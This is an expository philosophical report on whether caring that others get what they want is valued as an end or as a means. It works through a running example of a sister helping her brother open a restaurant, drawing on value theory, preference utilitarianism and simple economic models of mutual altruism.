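# Caring That Others Get What They Want: As an End or as a Means

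## Ends, means and the several ways a value can be derived

People often want others to get what they want. A father drives his daughter to chess tournaments though the game bores him. A widow carries out her husband's plans for a funeral that she finds gloomy. *Want-regarding concern*, as this report calls it, is concern that another gets what he or she wants. Philosophers disagree about what it rests on. Psychological egoists, who hold that all of a person's basic desires are for his or her own good, take it to be an indirect way of looking after oneself. Others think it rests on care for the other person's welfare, on the worth of the things people want, or on a requirement of reason that applies to everyone. Or perhaps some agents (an agent is anything that has goals and acts on them) have no further reason for caring whether others get what they want.

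Everyone in this dispute talks of ends and means, but an ordinary case shows how much those terms can obscure. Ruth's brother Daniel wants to open a restaurant. Ruth lends him money, reads through leases with him and spends her weekends painting the dining room. She has no particular love of restaurants, and when a friend asks why she is helping, she says it is because Daniel wants one.

A *terminal value* is something an agent values for its own sake, not for what it leads to; philosophers also call it a final or ultimate end. An *instrumental value* is something an agent values only because it helps to bring about something else the agent values. Ruth's painting is plainly instrumental, since if Daniel gave up the project tonight she would put the brushes away. The unclear part is what the painting is for, namely Daniel's getting what he wants. Ruth might value that too as a step towards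 something else, such as their mother's peace of mind, or an end to Daniel's complaints about his office job at every family dinner. Or it might be the place where her reasons stop. (It could be both. People can value a thing for itself and be glad of its effects as well.)

### The regress argument

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle gives the classic argument that reasons must stop somewhere. If we chose everything for the sake of something else, he says, the process would go on to infinity, and our desire would be "empty and vain". David Hume gave the argument its most familiar example in the eighteenth century, in *Concerning Moral Sentiment*. If a man is asked why he exercises, he will say that he wants to keep his health. If he is asked why he wants health, he will say that sickness is painful. If he is asked why he hates pain, he can give no answer. He might instead say that he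 needs health for his work, work for money and money for pleasure, but that chain also ends. Hume concluded that "something must be desirable on its own account".

The argument depends on a point Hume makes earlier in the same text, that if we were indifferent to an end, we would be equally indifferent to the means to it. So an agent who values a thing only as a means must value whatever it is a means to. This chain of dependence either reaches something the agent values for itself, goes on forever, or forms a circle. In an endless chain or a circle, each item matters only if the next one does, and nothing gives the agent a reason to care about any of them. Anyone who values something as a means therefore values something as an end.

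The claim about endless chains is the weak point. Coren (2018), in *Making Sense of the Sentence*, grants that Aristotle's conditional looks false as it stands, but defends it as a claim about ordinary human lives and psychology. That reading seems right. A man can exercise to stay fit for work and work to pay for the gym, and keep this up for years without feeling any emptiness. But he lacks a reason for the whole arrangement, and people tend to notice that eventually, though it isn't logically necessary that they do.

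Even if the argument is sound, it shows only that each chain has to end, and the chains need not all end in the same place. Some scholars have accused Aristotle of missing this, as though he had reasoned from "all roads end somewhere" to "there is some one place where they all end"; *The Alleged Fallacy in Nicomachean Ethics I.2* defends him against the charge. The argument also doesn't settle what sort of thing can come last. Hume did not think that only one's own feelings can end a chain, although both of his chains stop at the man's own pleasure or pain. In the same text he traces moral approval to "a feeling for the happiness of mankind", and he calls virtue an end that is desirable "without fee and reward". If Ruth says "because he wants it" and can add nothing more, she is in no worse a position than the man who cannot say why he hates pain.

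### Holding the effects fixed

The usual test of whether someone values a thing terminally is to hold all its further effects fixed and ask whether the person still cares. Imagine two futures for Ruth, one in which Daniel gets his restaurant and one in which he does not. In both, she has emigrated, has lost touch with the family, and will never learn which future came about. Her savings, her mother's mood and Daniel's feelings towards her are the same in both. So is Daniel's happiness, since Ruth might want the restaurant only for the good it will do him. If Ruth, thinking about it now, still prefers the future in which he gets it, at least some of her concern is not concern for the effects held fixed. If she no longer minds either way, the concern was probably instrumental.

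The test is useful, but it misleads in two ways. First, people are bad at deleting effects from an imagined scene. Ruth may stipulate that Daniel is equally happy in both futures but still picture his face on the opening night, and her preference may come from that picture. Second, the test removes only causal effects. As Tenen (2022) points out in *How Final and Non-Final Valuing Differ*, one can value a thing for the sake of something else without valuing it as a cause: a cook values a cup of sugar as a part of the cake, and a miner values a canary as a sign that the air is safe. Suppose Ruth really prizes her family's standing, and a restaurant with the family name over the door would be a sign of it. The restaurant would still be a sign of that standing with every effect held fixed, so Ruth would pass the test without valuing Daniel's getting what he wants for its own sake.

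The opposite mistake is to remove relationships from the thought experiment as well as effects. The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore used a harsher procedure, the isolation test, which asks whether a thing would have value if it existed entirely alone. *Value Theory* (2014) connects this test with a strict view of intrinsic goodness, on which a state's goodness can depend only on properties that involve no relation to other states. Ruth would have to contemplate a universe that contains one satisfied desire and nothing else. She might well feel nothing about it. But that universe contains neither Ruth nor her brother, and her concern was for him. Her indifference would show that her concern depends on a relationship, not that she values his success as a means.

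Tenen gives good reasons to distrust two quick ways of telling whether someone values a thing for its own sake. The first is to look for strong feeling. Ruth may be furious when the lease falls through, but people also slam the bonnet of a car that they value only for getting about. The second is to assume that whatever people value for its own sake is irreplaceable to them, and whatever they value for something else is replaceable. In one of Tenen's cases, Candace loses a ring that came from her partner's grandmother. She cares about the ring only for her partner's sake, yet no other ring will do. Similarly, Ruth can insist on a restaurant, and refuse to give Daniel a catering van instead, without valuing restaurants for themselves.

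### Korsgaard's two distinctions

Moore's test goes wrong for Ruth because it treats "valued for its own sake" and "good in itself, apart from everything else" as the same idea. The Kantian philosopher Christine Korsgaard separates the two in *Two Distinctions in Goodness* (1983), where she argues that the common contrast between intrinsic and instrumental value is a false one. One distinction is between valuing a thing as an end and valuing it as a means, so the opposite of "instrumental" is "final". The other is between intrinsic goodness, which a thing has in itself, and extrinsic goodness, which it gets from some other source.

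Once the distinctions are separated, a thing's value can be both final and extrinsic. Korsgaard's best-known example is a mink coat, in a passage that Tucker quotes and then disputes in *The Pen, the Dress, and the Coat*. People who want mink coats will not swap them for plastic parkas, even warmer ones, so they do not want the coats merely to keep out the cold. They may list a mink coat among their lifelong wishes, beside travel and peace of mind. Still, it would be absurd to call the coat good in itself, since its value depends on human physiology, the economy and what furs symbolise. Kant's treatment of happiness has the same structure, as Pakaluk (2007) notes in *Distinguished Distinctions*. We want happiness as an end, but for Kant it is good only in a person of good will.

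Korsgaard described instrumental valuing as valuing a thing "for the sake of something else", but Langton (2007), in *Objective and Unconditioned Value*, shows that this description is too broad. Langton's Rudolph values his wedding ring for the sake of his marriage, neither simply for itself nor for its effects. Langton therefore counts instrumental valuing, which is valuing a thing for its effects, as only one kind of valuing for the sake of something else. In another of her examples, Jane puts up with a yapping chihuahua for the sake of the friend who owns it. Ruth could similarly be backing the restaurant for Daniel's sake without using it to get something.

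Langton also separates how people value things from how things have value, which Korsgaard's wording tends to blend. Penicillin was valuable for thousands of years before anybody valued it. A miser values money for its own sake, although money is good only for what it buys. Whether Ruth terminally values Daniel's getting what he wants is therefore a psychological question, which evidence about Ruth can settle. That evidence can't settle the normative question of whether his getting what he wants is worth valuing in that way. Psychological egoism is a thesis about what people desire, so its truth would not imply that only one's own good is worth desiring. Likewise, a proof that other people's goals deserve weight for their own sake would not show that anyone gives them any.

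A *conditional terminal value* is something an agent values for its own sake, but only while some condition holds. Suppose that Ruth would stop caring whether Daniel got what he wanted if he swindled their mother. Her concern then depends on his decency towards the family, but she is not helping him in order to make him decent, and the restaurant would not make him so. An instrumental value is also conditional, but its condition is that the thing valued is useful. Langton finds both possibilities in Kant. Happiness might be good as a means, because it helps a good will do its duty, or it might be good because a good will deserves it, which would not make it a means.

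Ruth is not merely pleasing herself when her own desire plays a part in her choice. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999), in *A Distinction in Value*, criticise Korsgaard's phrase "the source of value" as ambiguous. It can mean the features that make a thing good, or whatever gives those features their standing. In their chess example, the position on the board makes a move legal, and the conventions of the game give the position that power. For Ruth, the feature that counts in favour of the restaurant is that Daniel wants it. Her caring about what he wants is in the background, like the conventions. She does not treat it as a reason for her choice, and if she did, she would be thinking about herself and no longer about him.

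Tucker denies that things can be good as ends because of their relation to something else, at least in the standard examples. In one of these, the philosopher Shelly Kagan suggests that the pen Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation might now be valuable for its own sake. Tucker argues that if it is, that is because it was once instrumentally valuable, and it was instrumentally valuable because the good it helped to bring about had value. "Because of" is transitive, so the pen is valuable because something else is, and a thing whose value depends in this way on another thing's value is not good as an end. Tucker would say that the pen has sentimental value instead. The same reasoning would apply to Ruth's case if Daniel's getting what he wants is good only because Daniel himself matters.

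Tucker's conclusion is about what has final value, so it leaves open what Ruth values and how. Part of the disagreement is about what "for its own sake" means. Tucker takes the phrase to exclude any dependence on the value of something else. Tenen wants an account that allows for family heirlooms, which people seem to cherish for their own sake even though the reason for cherishing them comes from a beloved relative. The definition of terminal value given above excludes only valuing a thing for what it leads to, so it fits the looser usage. On either usage, depending on another value is different from being a means to it.

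### Four things "derived" can mean

A *derived value* is one that an agent holds, or can justify, on the basis of another value. Being a means is only one way of being derived. Someone who insists that Ruth's concern for what Daniel wants "must be derived from something deeper" could be making any of four claims, and evidence for one is often not evidence for the others.

The claim might be that the concern is a means. Ruth wants Daniel to have his restaurant because he will then stop complaining, and she will have the quiet family dinners she wants. This is the claim that the fixed-effects test can check. If it is true, her interest in his plans should disappear once she gets quiet dinners some other way.

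It might instead be a claim about causes. Perhaps Ruth's parents praised her when she helped her little brother, and helping became a habit. That could be true without her present concern being a means to praise, just as a man's fear of dogs isn't a means to the bite that caused it. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen say that a wish to feel connected with Princess Diana may be part of what causes people to treasure a dress that belonged to her, yet their attitude may still not be instrumental. Every value has some causal history, including the hatred of pain at the end of Hume's chain. If having a cause stopped a value from being terminal, there would be no terminal values, but the regress argument gives some reason to think there are.

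A third possibility is that something else justifies the concern. If asked why Daniel's wishes should count for anything, Ruth may say that he is a person and that people matter. In a later discussion of valuing people and animals, Korsgaard writes that we normally show that we value people by conferring value on the objects of their choices or interests. On that account, Ruth's respect for Daniel grounds her concern for his project, but the concern is not a means to his importance as a person, because opening the restaurant does not produce that importance. *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) asks whether a thing is an ultimate concern, something on whose behalf a reason has its force. Here the ultimate concern would be Daniel, and Ruth would want him to get the restaurant for his sake. Since this is a claim about justification, it can be true even if Ruth has never thought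 about it, and her concern could continue unchanged even if it were false.

Finally, the concern may be one instance of a wider value. Perhaps Ruth cares that people in general, including Daniel, get what they want. His success would then be a small part of what she values, rather than a cause of it. One could test this by looking at how she treats the wishes of a colleague or a stranger. If she doesn't care about those, her value extends only to Daniel, or to her family.

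Suppose that they do move her. Her concern for Daniel's restaurant is then derived from a wider value, but that value is itself a concern that people get what they want. Someone who thinks such concern always rests on something else would need the wider value to be of a different kind, for example that people's lives go well whatever they want.

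## What is wanted when one wants others to get what they want

Suppose Daniel's doctor warns him that running a restaurant will wreck his health. Daniel believes the doctor but still wants the restaurant more than anything else. Until now, Ruth has not had to ask whether she wants Daniel's life to go well or wants him to get what he wants, because helping with the restaurant served both aims. *Welfare-regarding concern* is concern that another person's life goes well, whatever that person wants. If Ruth has only that kind of concern, she should probably stop helping with the restaurant.

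### Wants and welfare

Darwall (2002), in *Welfare and Rational Care*, takes caring for a person to be welfare-regarding. To care for Daniel is to want his good both for its own sake and for Daniel's sake. The second condition matters because somebody might want Daniel's good for its own sake without caring about Daniel at all. John Stuart Mill thought that people come to want money for itself because they associate it with the things it buys, and somebody might come to want Daniel's good through a similar association, or on a whim. If Daniel fell ill, that person would be frustrated, as people are when something they want fails to happen, whereas Ruth, who cares for Daniel, would be sad for him.

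Darwall defines what is good for a person as what it would be rational to want for that person insofar as one cares about them. He does not equate this with what the person wants or values, even when the person is being rational. A man in a deep depression may agree that an evening with friends would be better for him, and then ask why that matters. He is wrong to think it doesn't matter, but he isn't contradicting himself. People also pursue things they value even when doing so leaves them worse off, which would be impossible if realising a value were the same as benefiting from it.

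On this account Daniel's wants still matter a good deal, since Darwall thinks that helping people realise their values is almost always a significant part of advancing their welfare. But they matter because satisfying them contributes to his good, so Ruth's interest in them should lapse when they conflict with it. Her concern for his wants would then be derived from her concern for his good, though it would not always be instrumental, since getting what he wants may be part of his good and not only a cause of it.

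Even if Darwall is right about what care is, it doesn't follow that care is the only attitude one can take towards people for their own sake. Darwall himself distinguishes sympathy, in which we see a person as someone who cares for her would, from empathy, in which we imagine how things look from her standpoint. When Ruth sympathizes with her brother, she sees him about to ruin his health, but when she empathizes with him, she sees the restaurant as he does, as worth the harm to his health.

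Kyla Ebels-Duggan's article "Against Beneficence" (2008) gives an account of love closer to that second standpoint. On this account, to love someone is to share their ends, and not primarily to aim at their welfare. Stern and Watts, in *Love's Object, Love's Aim*, therefore list Ebels-Duggan among the theorists who separate love from care. The account has some appeal, because a sister who treats Daniel's plans merely as evidence about what would do him good is treating him rather like a patient. He might prefer a sister who took his decision to open a restaurant as a reason to help him open one.

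*Harmful Beneficence* warns against making the satisfaction of other people's self-chosen ends the main aim of helping them. Such help can damage a dependent person's ability to choose freely from her own values and to use her own resources later. If Ruth negotiates every lease and pays every supplier, Daniel may end up with a restaurant that he can't run. This danger is real, but it seems to count more against focusing narrowly on one present want than against caring that others get what they want. Daniel presumably also wants to be able to run the restaurant, and he will want other things next year.

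"Sharing an end" is also ambiguous. It could mean that Ruth comes to want a restaurant, much as Daniel does, or that she wants Daniel to get one. The difference matters little while they are painting the dining room, but it matters much more later.

### Letting people direct their own weight

Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, discusses wants and welfare in morality generally. Consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, usually take people into account by promoting their well-being. Many also define well-being in terms of preferences, which Sobel argues leads to a dilemma.

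If everything a person prefers counts towards her well-being, then a woman who would rather save 10,000 acres of rainforest than advance her career is, by definition, better off saving the forest. She can never knowingly sacrifice her own good for something she cares about more. If only some of her preferences count, she can make such a sacrifice, but her well-being then leaves out much of what matters to her, and she can fairly ask why others should attend only to what benefits her.

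Sobel proposes the *autonomy principle*, which says that an informed person should decide for herself where to put the weight she is due in moral deliberation, knowing how it will be combined with everyone else's. Sobel compares overriding that decision to what a waiter does when you order the salad, he asks what you would want if health didn't matter, you say ice cream, and he brings ice cream. He has served one of your preferences, but not the one you wanted him to act on. The principle doesn't reward people for having expensive tastes, because it lets them control only what their weight supports, not how much weight they get.

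Following the principle means passing up chances to make people's lives go better. It also faces an objection from urgency. T. M. Scanlon observed that a man may be willing to go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god, and yet have a weaker claim on others for help with the monument than for help with food. Sobel answers that this objection also counts against well-being, because if urgency is what matters, we should favor something narrower, such as basic needs. This seems a good reply to anyone who treats well-being as the obvious default, though it leaves basic needs as a rival.

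Under the autonomy principle, Daniel's wants would count for Ruth because they are his and because he would endorse being taken into account that way, so her concern for them would rest on respect for him. If he cared more about the rainforest than about his restaurant, he could direct all the weight she gives his wants to the forest, and she would serve him by saving trees he will never see.

### Satisfied wants and wanted things

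When Ruth saves the trees on Daniel's account, does she value the trees or the fact that Daniel gets his wish? Philosophers have mostly treated this as a question about *preference utilitarianism*. Zinke, in *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, defines the theory as the view that an action is morally good if and only if it maximises overall preference satisfaction. A preference that something be so is satisfied just when it is so, even if the person with the preference doesn't know about it or feel anything.

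In *Value Based on Preferences*, Rabinowicz and Österberg (1996) distinguish two versions of the view that value depends on preferences. They disagree about which is better, so they wrote much of the paper as a dialogue. Österberg defends the *satisfaction view*, which says that what matters is satisfying a preference, whatever it is for. Rabinowicz defends the *object view*, which says that what matters is the thing preferred, because it is preferred. Both mean preferences for things wanted for their own sake, perhaps after those preferences are corrected for ignorance and bad reasoning.

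Rabinowicz (1996), in *Värde grundat på preferens*, a shorter Swedish version of his side of the argument, uses the example of the rainforest. If we want it to survive for its own sake, we get our wish exactly when it survives, so the two views seem to agree until we imagine people who don't care about forests. On the satisfaction view, the value of that imagined situation depends on the preferences people would have in it, while on Rabinowicz's object view it depends on the preferences people actually have about it. So if we want the forest to survive even in a world where people are indifferent to it, then on the object view its survival would be good there too, although it would satisfy nobody in that world. Rabinowicz explains this with an analogy he owes to Krister Bykvist. A convention fixes how long a metre is, but an umbrella one metre long would keep its length in a world with a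 different convention. Similarly, actual preferences fix what is valuable, and it stays valuable in worlds where preferences differ.

Rabinowicz and Österberg connect the two views with two pictures of the ideal moral agent. The *spectator* steps back from her own concerns and wishes everyone well, without necessarily wanting what they want. The *participant* identifies with each person in turn and adopts that person's preferences, so she wants the same things for their own sake. Ruth would want Daniel to get his wish if she were a spectator, but she would want a restaurant if she were a participant.

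When her friend asks why she is helping, Ruth says it is because Daniel wants a restaurant. That answer fits the spectator better. *On Two Interpretations of the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Prudential Value* (Van Weelden, 2018) quotes a passage in which Philip Pettit and Michael Smith explain why. People can act on their own desires without thinking about them, because their attention is on the thing they desire. But to take another person's desire into account, they have to think about that desire and treat it as a consideration.

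Rabinowicz has two arguments about whether satisfaction could be a terminal value. In the first, a man wants to understand relativity theory out of pure curiosity. He cares about understanding it and may be indifferent to the fact that this would satisfy one of his desires, so the satisfaction view puts all the value in something he doesn't care about. The second argument comes from Joseph Butler, the eighteenth-century bishop, who pointed out that we could not act on self-love if we had no particular passions for it to serve. Similarly, if people wanted only that their wants be satisfied, they would have no wants to satisfy. The satisfaction view depends on ordinary wants while denying that the things wanted have any value.

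Both arguments are strong against the claim that satisfaction is the *only* thing of value. But Rabinowicz grants that it might be one value among others, and that many people seem to give it independent weight. Butler's problem does not arise for Ruth, because Daniel wants something for himself. It would arise only if Daniel and everyone else wanted nothing except that others get what they want.

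The spectator and participant models have fared less well. McNaughton and Garrard (1996), in a comment on the dialogue, doubt that detachment leads to the satisfaction view. They ask why, if stepping back makes the forest cease to matter, it would still matter that humans get what they want. They think the view arises more simply, because utilitarians care about welfare and some of them think welfare consists in having one's preferences satisfied. They find the participant's route to the object view more plausible, but point out that sympathy might require only sharing another person's feelings, not coming to value what that person values.

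Critics have also asked whether the object view is a form of utilitarianism. van Roojen (1996) suggests that the view is naturally motivated by the thought that people are the best judges of what is valuable, and that this thought gives one a reason to defer to their preferences but no reason to be concerned for their welfare. Torbjörn Tännsjö called the view a list of objective goods combined with a theory about where their goodness comes from. Rabinowicz replies that one can't draw a sharp line between theories about the nature of value and theories about what has value.

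That may be so, but McNaughton and Garrard, who also deny that the object view is utilitarian, seem right that the dispute doesn't depend on where that line falls. In Rabinowicz's theory, the role of preferences is to determine what goes on the list of things that matter, and neither the preferences nor the people who hold them need be on that list.

Van Roojen's repair is to say that the things a person desires make up *that person's* good, and to judge each situation by the preferences people would have in it. Van Weelden defends an object view of this more personal kind as a theory of welfare. On this view, if Ronnie wants to dance, the dancing is good for him. On the rival "combo" view, the combination of the dancing and his wanting to dance is good for him. The two theories may agree completely about how well off Ronnie is and still disagree about what is good for him and why. Ruth could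 adopt the personal version and regard the restaurant as good for Daniel without having to believe that the world needs another restaurant.

### Changing the want to fit the world

Ruth could also make sure Daniel gets what he wants by changing what he wants. If a few sessions with a hypnotist would make him love his office job, she could save her money and her weekends.

Zinke takes this possibility seriously. A teenager called Ann longs to be a pop star, but her voice is terrible and lessons won't help. Her parents can't satisfy that want, so Zinke thinks they should try to change it, perhaps by encouraging an interest in painting or sport, or by introducing her to punk. Years later, Ann wants to honeymoon in the mountains and her fiancé wants to go to the sea, but they can afford only one trip. Here too, it seems right to try to change what one of them wants.

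Preference utilitarianism, however, has no reason to stop at such cases. Zinke imagines a "preference adjustment machine" that deletes every unsatisfied preference and makes people want, as strongly as possible, whatever is already the case. If the number of fish in the Amazon is even, they will strongly want it to be even. Most people would hate the idea of being plugged in, but the machine first changes their wants about their own wants. Everyone ends up with the maximum satisfaction. To avoid this result, Zinke considers a rule that we should satisfy people's actual preferences where we can and change them only where we can't. But the natural reasons for this rule appeal to autonomy or to people shaping their own preferences, and a theory that values only the total of satisfied preferences has no natural place for either.

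The hypnotist case does not raise this difficulty for the object view. Daniel wants a restaurant, and making him love his office would not give him one. If he also now wants nobody to tamper with his ambitions, that preference applies to a future in which somebody does, even if he would be content in it.

Daniel might also simply change his mind. Heathwood (2014), in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, describes someone who wants for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday but dreads it when the day comes. Making him jump would do him no favour. Many wants are, in a phrase Heathwood uses, "conditional on their own persistence", meaning that we want the thing only if we still want it when the time comes. Daniel's want is presumably of this kind, since he doesn't want to be stuck with a restaurant after he has come to hate cooking. But he could still distinguish between losing interest for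 his own reasons and losing it through hypnosis, and Ruth would have to respect that distinction to respect what he wants. This may also be why Ann's parents seem innocent, since they put other things in front of her and leave it to her whether she comes to want them.

### Making wants in order to satisfy them

Derek Parfit imagined an offer to test theories on which a life goes better the more satisfied desires it contains. He would inject you with an addictive drug, and every morning from then on you would wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection. He would give you all the drug you needed, so you could satisfy the desire at once. Parfit expected few people to accept the offer.

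Heathwood considers the replies. Parfit's is to count only desires about one's life as a whole, or a large part of it, but some people have no such desires. Others would count only desires a person wants to have, which leaves out the desires of animals and of people who never reflect on what they desire. Heathwood suggests counting only desires whose objects really appeal to the person, since an addict may be driven to take a drug that doesn't appeal to him at all.

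These repairs to theories of welfare specify which wants count once somebody has them, but they do not explain why there could be reason to create new ones. Parents who teach a child to love music create a want and then satisfy it, and most of us think this is kind. But they do it because music is worth loving or because the child will be happier, and hardly because the world will then contain one more satisfied want. Concern for the child's welfare can give a reason to create wants, while concern that she gets what she wants applies only once she wants something.

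The same problem arises with people who do not yet exist. Zinke notes that the adjustment machine could increase the total further by creating new subjects with preferences. This would be a gain on a satisfaction view that adds up everyone's satisfied wants. Such a view would also favour people who are easily pleased, because satisfying them takes fewer resources.

Rabinowicz's participant, by contrast, identifies only with actual people. If she had to take up every possible point of view, there would be too many, and they might well cancel out. When asked why merely possible preferences shouldn't count, Rabinowicz responds by asking why we don't grieve over the horrors in merely possible worlds. He allows that the importance of the difference between the real and the unreal may be a brute fact.

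That reply works better for thought experiments than for decisions. When a couple are deciding whether to have a child, the child's preferences will be actual if they have the child and merely possible if they don't. A rule to count only actual preferences can't guide them, because which preferences it counts depends on their choice. They might say instead that the child's wants will matter if there is a child. This gives them a reason not to create someone whose every want would go unmet, but no reason to create someone for the sake of meeting her wants. Many people find that combination natural, but it is hard to defend, because one has to explain why a possible child's frustrated wants count against having her when her satisfied wants don't count in favour.

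### Wants whose owners never find out

In another of Parfit's cases, you meet a stranger with a disease that people believe is fatal. You feel sympathy and strongly want the stranger to be cured. You never meet again, and later the stranger is cured without your knowing. Parfit thinks it implausible that the cure makes *your* life go better, though a simple desire theory of welfare implies that it does.

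One reply is to count only satisfactions you are aware of, but then a spouse's affair does you no harm if you never discover it. Another is to count only desires about yourself, but a devoted fan seems to benefit when their team wins. Some philosophers accept that the cure benefits you.

Want-regarding concern doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. A friend who cares that you get what you want could be glad, on your account, that the stranger recovered, without thinking you any better off. Similarly, a widow may give her husband the gloomy funeral he planned simply because he wanted it, without believing that it benefits a dead man.

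The cure is a good outcome on both the satisfaction view and the object view, but your friend is glad that your wish came true on the first and that the stranger is well on the second. If she takes over your wish completely, as the participant does, she ends up caring about the stranger, and your only part is to have drawn her attention to him.

The object view, at least in Rabinowicz's version, therefore begins as a concern for other agents and turns into a concern for whatever they care about. The summed satisfaction view has a different problem, which is that it values the satisfaction of wants without regard to who has them. It allows Ruth to replace a want of Daniel's that is hard to satisfy with an easier one, or to replace Daniel with somebody easier to please, provided that the total goes up. An agent could value that total terminally, just as someone could value having as many completed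 stamp collections in the world as possible. But this would be concern for a quantity, and Daniel would matter only because some of the satisfaction is his.

Ruth's concern is for Daniel only if it starts from him and from the wants he has or comes to have in his own way. She then wants him to get those things because he wants them, and she wants this for his sake, in Darwall's sense, although the direct object of her desire is not his welfare. This doesn't make his success a means to something else. It can be a terminal value for her even if she values it because Daniel matters, and valuing it gives her no reason to manufacture wants in him or in anyone else.

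## How one agent's preferences can depend on another's

Daniel is fond of his sister Ruth, so one of the things he wants is for her to get what she wants. Ruth also wants Daniel to get what he wants. To work out how far Daniel has got what he wants, we first have to know how far Ruth has, which in turn depends on how far Daniel has. If there is no way out of this circle, caring as an end that others get what they want makes sense only when nobody returns that concern.

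### Two people who care about each other

Economists get out of the circle by writing it as a pair of equations. An agent's *own wants* are the preferences it has apart from any concern for others' preferences. They need not be selfish, since Daniel's wish for the rainforest to survive would be one of his. Let u1 stand for how well an outcome meets Ruth's own wants, and U1 for how well it meets all her wants, including her concern for Daniel. Let u2 and U2 stand for the same things in Daniel's case. If Ruth gives Daniel's overall satisfaction a weight of a, and he gives hers a weight of b, then:

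U1 = u1 + a·U2

U2 = u2 + b·U1

Putting the second equation into the first gives U1 = u1 + a·u2 + ab·U1, and collecting the U1 terms gives:

U1 = (u1 + a·u2) / (1 − ab)

The same steps for Daniel give U2 = (u2 + b·u1) / (1 − ab). The right-hand side contains only each person's own wants and the weights, so the definition is no longer circular.

Suppose Ruth could spend all her savings on a long trip, which is worth 10 to her own wants and nothing to Daniel's. Or she could take a shorter trip, worth 8 to her, and lend Daniel the rest of the money, which is worth 6 to him. If she considered only her own wants, she would take the long trip. Now suppose each of them gives the other a weight of 0.5, so that 1 − ab is 0.75.

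| Option | Ruth's own wants | Daniel's own wants | Ruth's total | Daniel's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long trip | 10 | 0 | 13.3 | 6.7 |
| Shorter trip and loan | 8 | 6 | 14.7 | 13.3 |

Ruth now picks the shorter trip. One can also calculate these totals step by step. The long trip gives Ruth 10, and Daniel's pleasure on her behalf is worth 5 to him, which adds 2.5 to Ruth's total, and so on. Each addition to Ruth's total is a quarter of the one before, so her total approaches 13.3.

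The divisor, 0.75, is the same for both options, so it doesn't affect which one Ruth prefers. She ranks them by u1 + a·u2, which doesn't depend on b. So when only two people are involved, Ruth makes the same choices whether she cares about everything Daniel wants or only about his own wants, and she would make those choices even if he didn't care about her at all.

This weakens an objection that David Bell and Ralph Keeney raised in 2009. If a man enjoys his dinner more because his wife is enjoying hers, and she enjoys hers more because he is enjoying his, the same meal seems to count repeatedly. Bell and Keeney therefore limit each person's concern to the other's own wants. Simon, Saari and Keller (2020), in *Interdependent Altruistic Preference Models*, defend a wider concern that includes the other's concern for them, because it captures the other person's preferences more accurately.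 They reply that one can solve the equations directly instead of summing the endless series. That reply works for two people, because the repeated counting only multiplies every option's total by the same number.

Even strongly altruistic people can go on disagreeing about what to do, as Simon and colleagues point out. If the loan were worth only 3 to Daniel, Ruth would prefer the long trip (10 against 9.5, before dividing) and Daniel would prefer the loan (7 against 5), even though each cares about what the other wants.

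### Too much concern

The formula fails when ab reaches 1. In *Games of Love and Hate*, Ray and Vohra (2020) use an example from the economist David Pearce in which each person's total is 1 plus the other's total. No pair of numbers can satisfy this, because each would have to be larger than the other.

When ab is above 1, there is a solution, but it is absurd. If Ruth and Daniel each give the other a weight of 2, Ruth's total is −(u1 + 2·u2)/3. The long trip then scores about −3.3, the shorter trip and loan about −6.7, and an outcome in which neither gets anything scores 0, the best of the three. Pearce explained why no real process corresponds to these figures. If Ruth loses one unit, Daniel loses two on her account, Ruth then loses another four on his, and the losses keep growing without limit.

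Two people can still be very devoted to each other. Suppose each gives the other's *own* wants twice the weight of their own, so that Ruth ranks outcomes by u1 + 2·u2 and Daniel by u2 + 2·u1. These preferences are well defined. The weights are limited only when each person's concern also takes in the other's concern. Then the product of their weights, ab, has to stay below 1, so at most one of them can put the other first. For example, Ruth could give Daniel a weight of 3 if he gave her only 0.2.

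A terminal concern for others' wants is therefore well defined even when it is mutual, as long as it is limited in strength or covers only what they want for themselves. The second restriction leaves out what Daniel wants for Ruth, which may be one of the things he wants most.

### Nobody with wants of their own

Suppose neither person has any wants of their own, so u1 and u2 are zero for every option. If ab is below 1, both totals are also zero for every option, so the two are indifferent between all their options even though each still cares whether the other gets what they want. If both weights are exactly 1, the equations only require the two totals to be equal, so both could be any number. Ray and Vohra give another case, from Vásquez and Weretka, in which each person's total is the square root of the other's. Both totals could then be 0 or both could be 1, so the two could be unhappy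 or happy together, and nothing that happens to them determines which.

In *A Theory of Justice*, the philosopher John Rawls (1971) makes the same point without equations. He imagines people who all vote to do whatever everyone else wants to do. Nothing gets settled, because there is nothing to decide. He concludes that a perfect altruist can fulfil his desire only if someone else has independent, "first-order" desires. Rawls was explaining why the parties to his imagined social contract could not simply be perfect altruists. Questions of justice arise between people whose claims conflict, so he needed at least two people who wanted something other than whatever everyone else wanted.

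Only one person needs to have wants of their own for there to be something to do. If Daniel wants a restaurant and a hundred other people want only that others get what they want, all hundred and one can work on a restaurant. The example proves only that someone must have wants of their own, not that everyone must. Ruth could have concern for Daniel's wants as her only terminal value, with u1 at zero throughout, and she would then rank outcomes as he does.

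The example also doesn't show that Ruth's concern is instrumental. Someone who values keeping her promises for its own sake has nothing to do until she makes one, but keeping promises is still not a means to something else for her. In the same way, Ruth's concern gives her nothing to do until Daniel wants something. Rawls calls love and benevolence second-order notions because they seek to further a good "that is already given". This describes their aim but doesn't settle whether people value that aim as an end.

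### Counting a favourite more than once

Rawls adds that a benevolent person doesn't know what to do when the people they love have conflicting claims. One way to settle such conflicts is to weight the claims, but once three people are involved, Ruth's final weights may differ from the ones she started with.

Suppose Ruth gives Daniel and their mother a weight of 0.5 each. Their mother gives Daniel 0.5, and to keep the arithmetic short, neither of them gives any weight to Ruth, and Daniel gives none to his mother. If d, m and r stand for how well an outcome meets the own wants of Daniel, the mother and Ruth, the mother's total is m + 0.5·d. Ruth's total is therefore:

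r + 0.5·d + 0.5·(m + 0.5·d) = r + 0.75·d + 0.5·m

Ruth meant to care equally about Daniel and their mother, but she gives Daniel's own wants 1.5 times as much weight as their mother's, because she counts his wants once directly and again through their mother's concern for him. If Ruth can do something worth 5 to Daniel or something worth 7 to their mother, she will choose Daniel, because the first adds 3.75 to her total and the second adds 3.5. Ruth can also end up giving weight to the wants of people she has never met. If her mother cares about a neighbour, Ruth's total will include the neighbour's wants to some degree.

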